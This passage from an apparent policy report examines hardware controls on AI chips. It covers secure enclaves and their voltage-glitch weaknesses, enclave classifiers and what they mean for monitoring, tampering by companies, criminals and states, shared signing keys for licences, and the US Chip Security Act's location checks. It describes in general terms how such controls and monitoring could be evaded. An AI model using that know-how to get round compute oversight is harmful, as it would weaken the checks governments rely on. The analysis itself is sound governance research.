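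This protects the contract less well than keeping it in the building. Researchers have repeatedly broken into SGX, Intel's best-known protected area, for example by disturbing the processor's voltage. Ansari notes that designers of these systems generally don't try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks, and a cloud company has physical access to its servers. A customer still depends on the network and on the company's willingness to provide the service.

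Large models have been difficult to protect in this way. Gomes cites a test of a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion weights, which ran at about 26 tokens a second in a protected area on an Intel processor. Graphics chips were about 12 times as fast as processors on average. Ansari reports that Nvidia's version did not yet work across several chips, though the company planned to add this. Google's on-site Gemini runs in protected virtual machines on a server with eight Nvidia chips, which suggests that this limit is already disappearing.

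The effect on monitoring depends on who chooses the program in the protected area. If the model's developer chooses it, the program can include a classifier that blocks dangerous requests without any person reading them, and attestation can prove to the customer that nothing else leaves the protected area. The developer would lose the stored conversations that let investigators connect twenty suspicious accounts, unless the classifier also sent out alerts. If a customer rents the server and chooses the program, there may be no classifier, and the cloud company can monitor only billing records and network traffic.

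### Old chips, tampering and small models

None of these controls would affect most chips people already own. Gomes replies that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also allowed a transition of several years. If all new AI chips had controls, the uncontrolled share of computing power would shrink. For instance, if the world's total computing power doubled every year, today's chips would make up about 6% of it after four years.

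The comparison has a weakness. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of the chemicals released, so a small remaining share does little harm, but a cyberattack may need only one server. Old chips also become more useful as people publish better models for them.

Owners may also break the controls. Ansari divides possible attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid fees or paperwork would mostly attack the software, and signed firmware can largely stop them. A well-funded criminal group could buy tools that read a chip's secrets from its power use or make it skip a check by disturbing its voltage. Ansari doubts that Petrie's 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against this. A state could cut chips open and rewire them with an ion beam, but it could not realistically do this to thousands of chips, so it would do better to plant a flaw at the factory.

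Ansari concludes that the controls need not be unbreakable, as long as they make cheating cost more than obeying and, against states, ensure that cheating leaves traces an inspector can find. This approach is well suited to stopping a government that needs 10,000 chips for a secret training run, but not a gang that needs eight and expects no inspector.

Small models are harder to control through chips because they run on the ordinary processors in laptops and phones as well as on gaming cards. Ansari cites Puri's warning that even models far below the legal thresholds can be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds enough to cover them would disrupt much harmless research and business. Chip controls are therefore better suited to limiting large training runs and thousands of simultaneous copies than to stopping one person from running one model.

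### Who holds the signing key

Whoever signs the licences can stop the machines that need them. If a foreign ministry's own server had needed an American licence in June 2026, Washington could have stopped that server as well as Fable 5, but only once the server's current licence expired. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such schemes, inspects nuclear plants with their governments' consent and cannot shut them down. Ansari therefore considers remote shutdown more difficult politically than technically.

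The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, answers a narrower version of this objection by saying that the checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is plausible for a signal that reveals only where a chip is, but it does not address a licence that a government can refuse to renew.

Several governments could share the power to sign. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all members of a group or from a majority. If all five members of a group had to sign, any one of them could stop every chip by not signing, while a majority rule would still work if two were unreachable or hostile. Gomes also proposes that bodies such as the African Union and Mercosur check compliance in their own regions, so that rich countries do not control the whole process. No prototype of shared signing exists, according to Ansari, and its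 designers have not decided what happens when a member fails to respond.

A licensing system also creates a single point of failure. A thief who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips, and a long breakdown at the licensing body could halt hospitals and banks in many countries at once. Longer licences, and chips that slow down gradually when a licence expires, give people more time to repair a breakdown, but they also give a thief or a rogue operator more time to use the chips.

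### Location checks in the US Congress

The United States is close to requiring the most mature of these controls, a check on where exported chips are. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It contains three export control bills, including the Chip Security Act (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill on 9 December but was on track to do so within days. It has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

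When the Act was introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to put its main requirements in place, according to Legis1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. By June, a draft from the House Rules Committee (2026) gave the department a year. The draft covered advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country, and required a mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted them.

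The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, later said that Nvidia staff had told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so the claim rests on Foster's account alone. His account is consistent with the demonstrations on H100s, but those do not show that the method works on millions of chips whose owners may not cooperate.

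The Chip Security Act may not lead to any new technology inside chips. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version let the Commerce Department choose among about four methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman worries that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming could move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by visiting at short notice.

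Even the strictest option, a signal from the chip, would reveal only the chip's location. It would not count operations, identify the model or switch anything off. In the March and June versions, the location rule applied only to chips abroad, so it would not affect a server in Ohio running an open-weight model.
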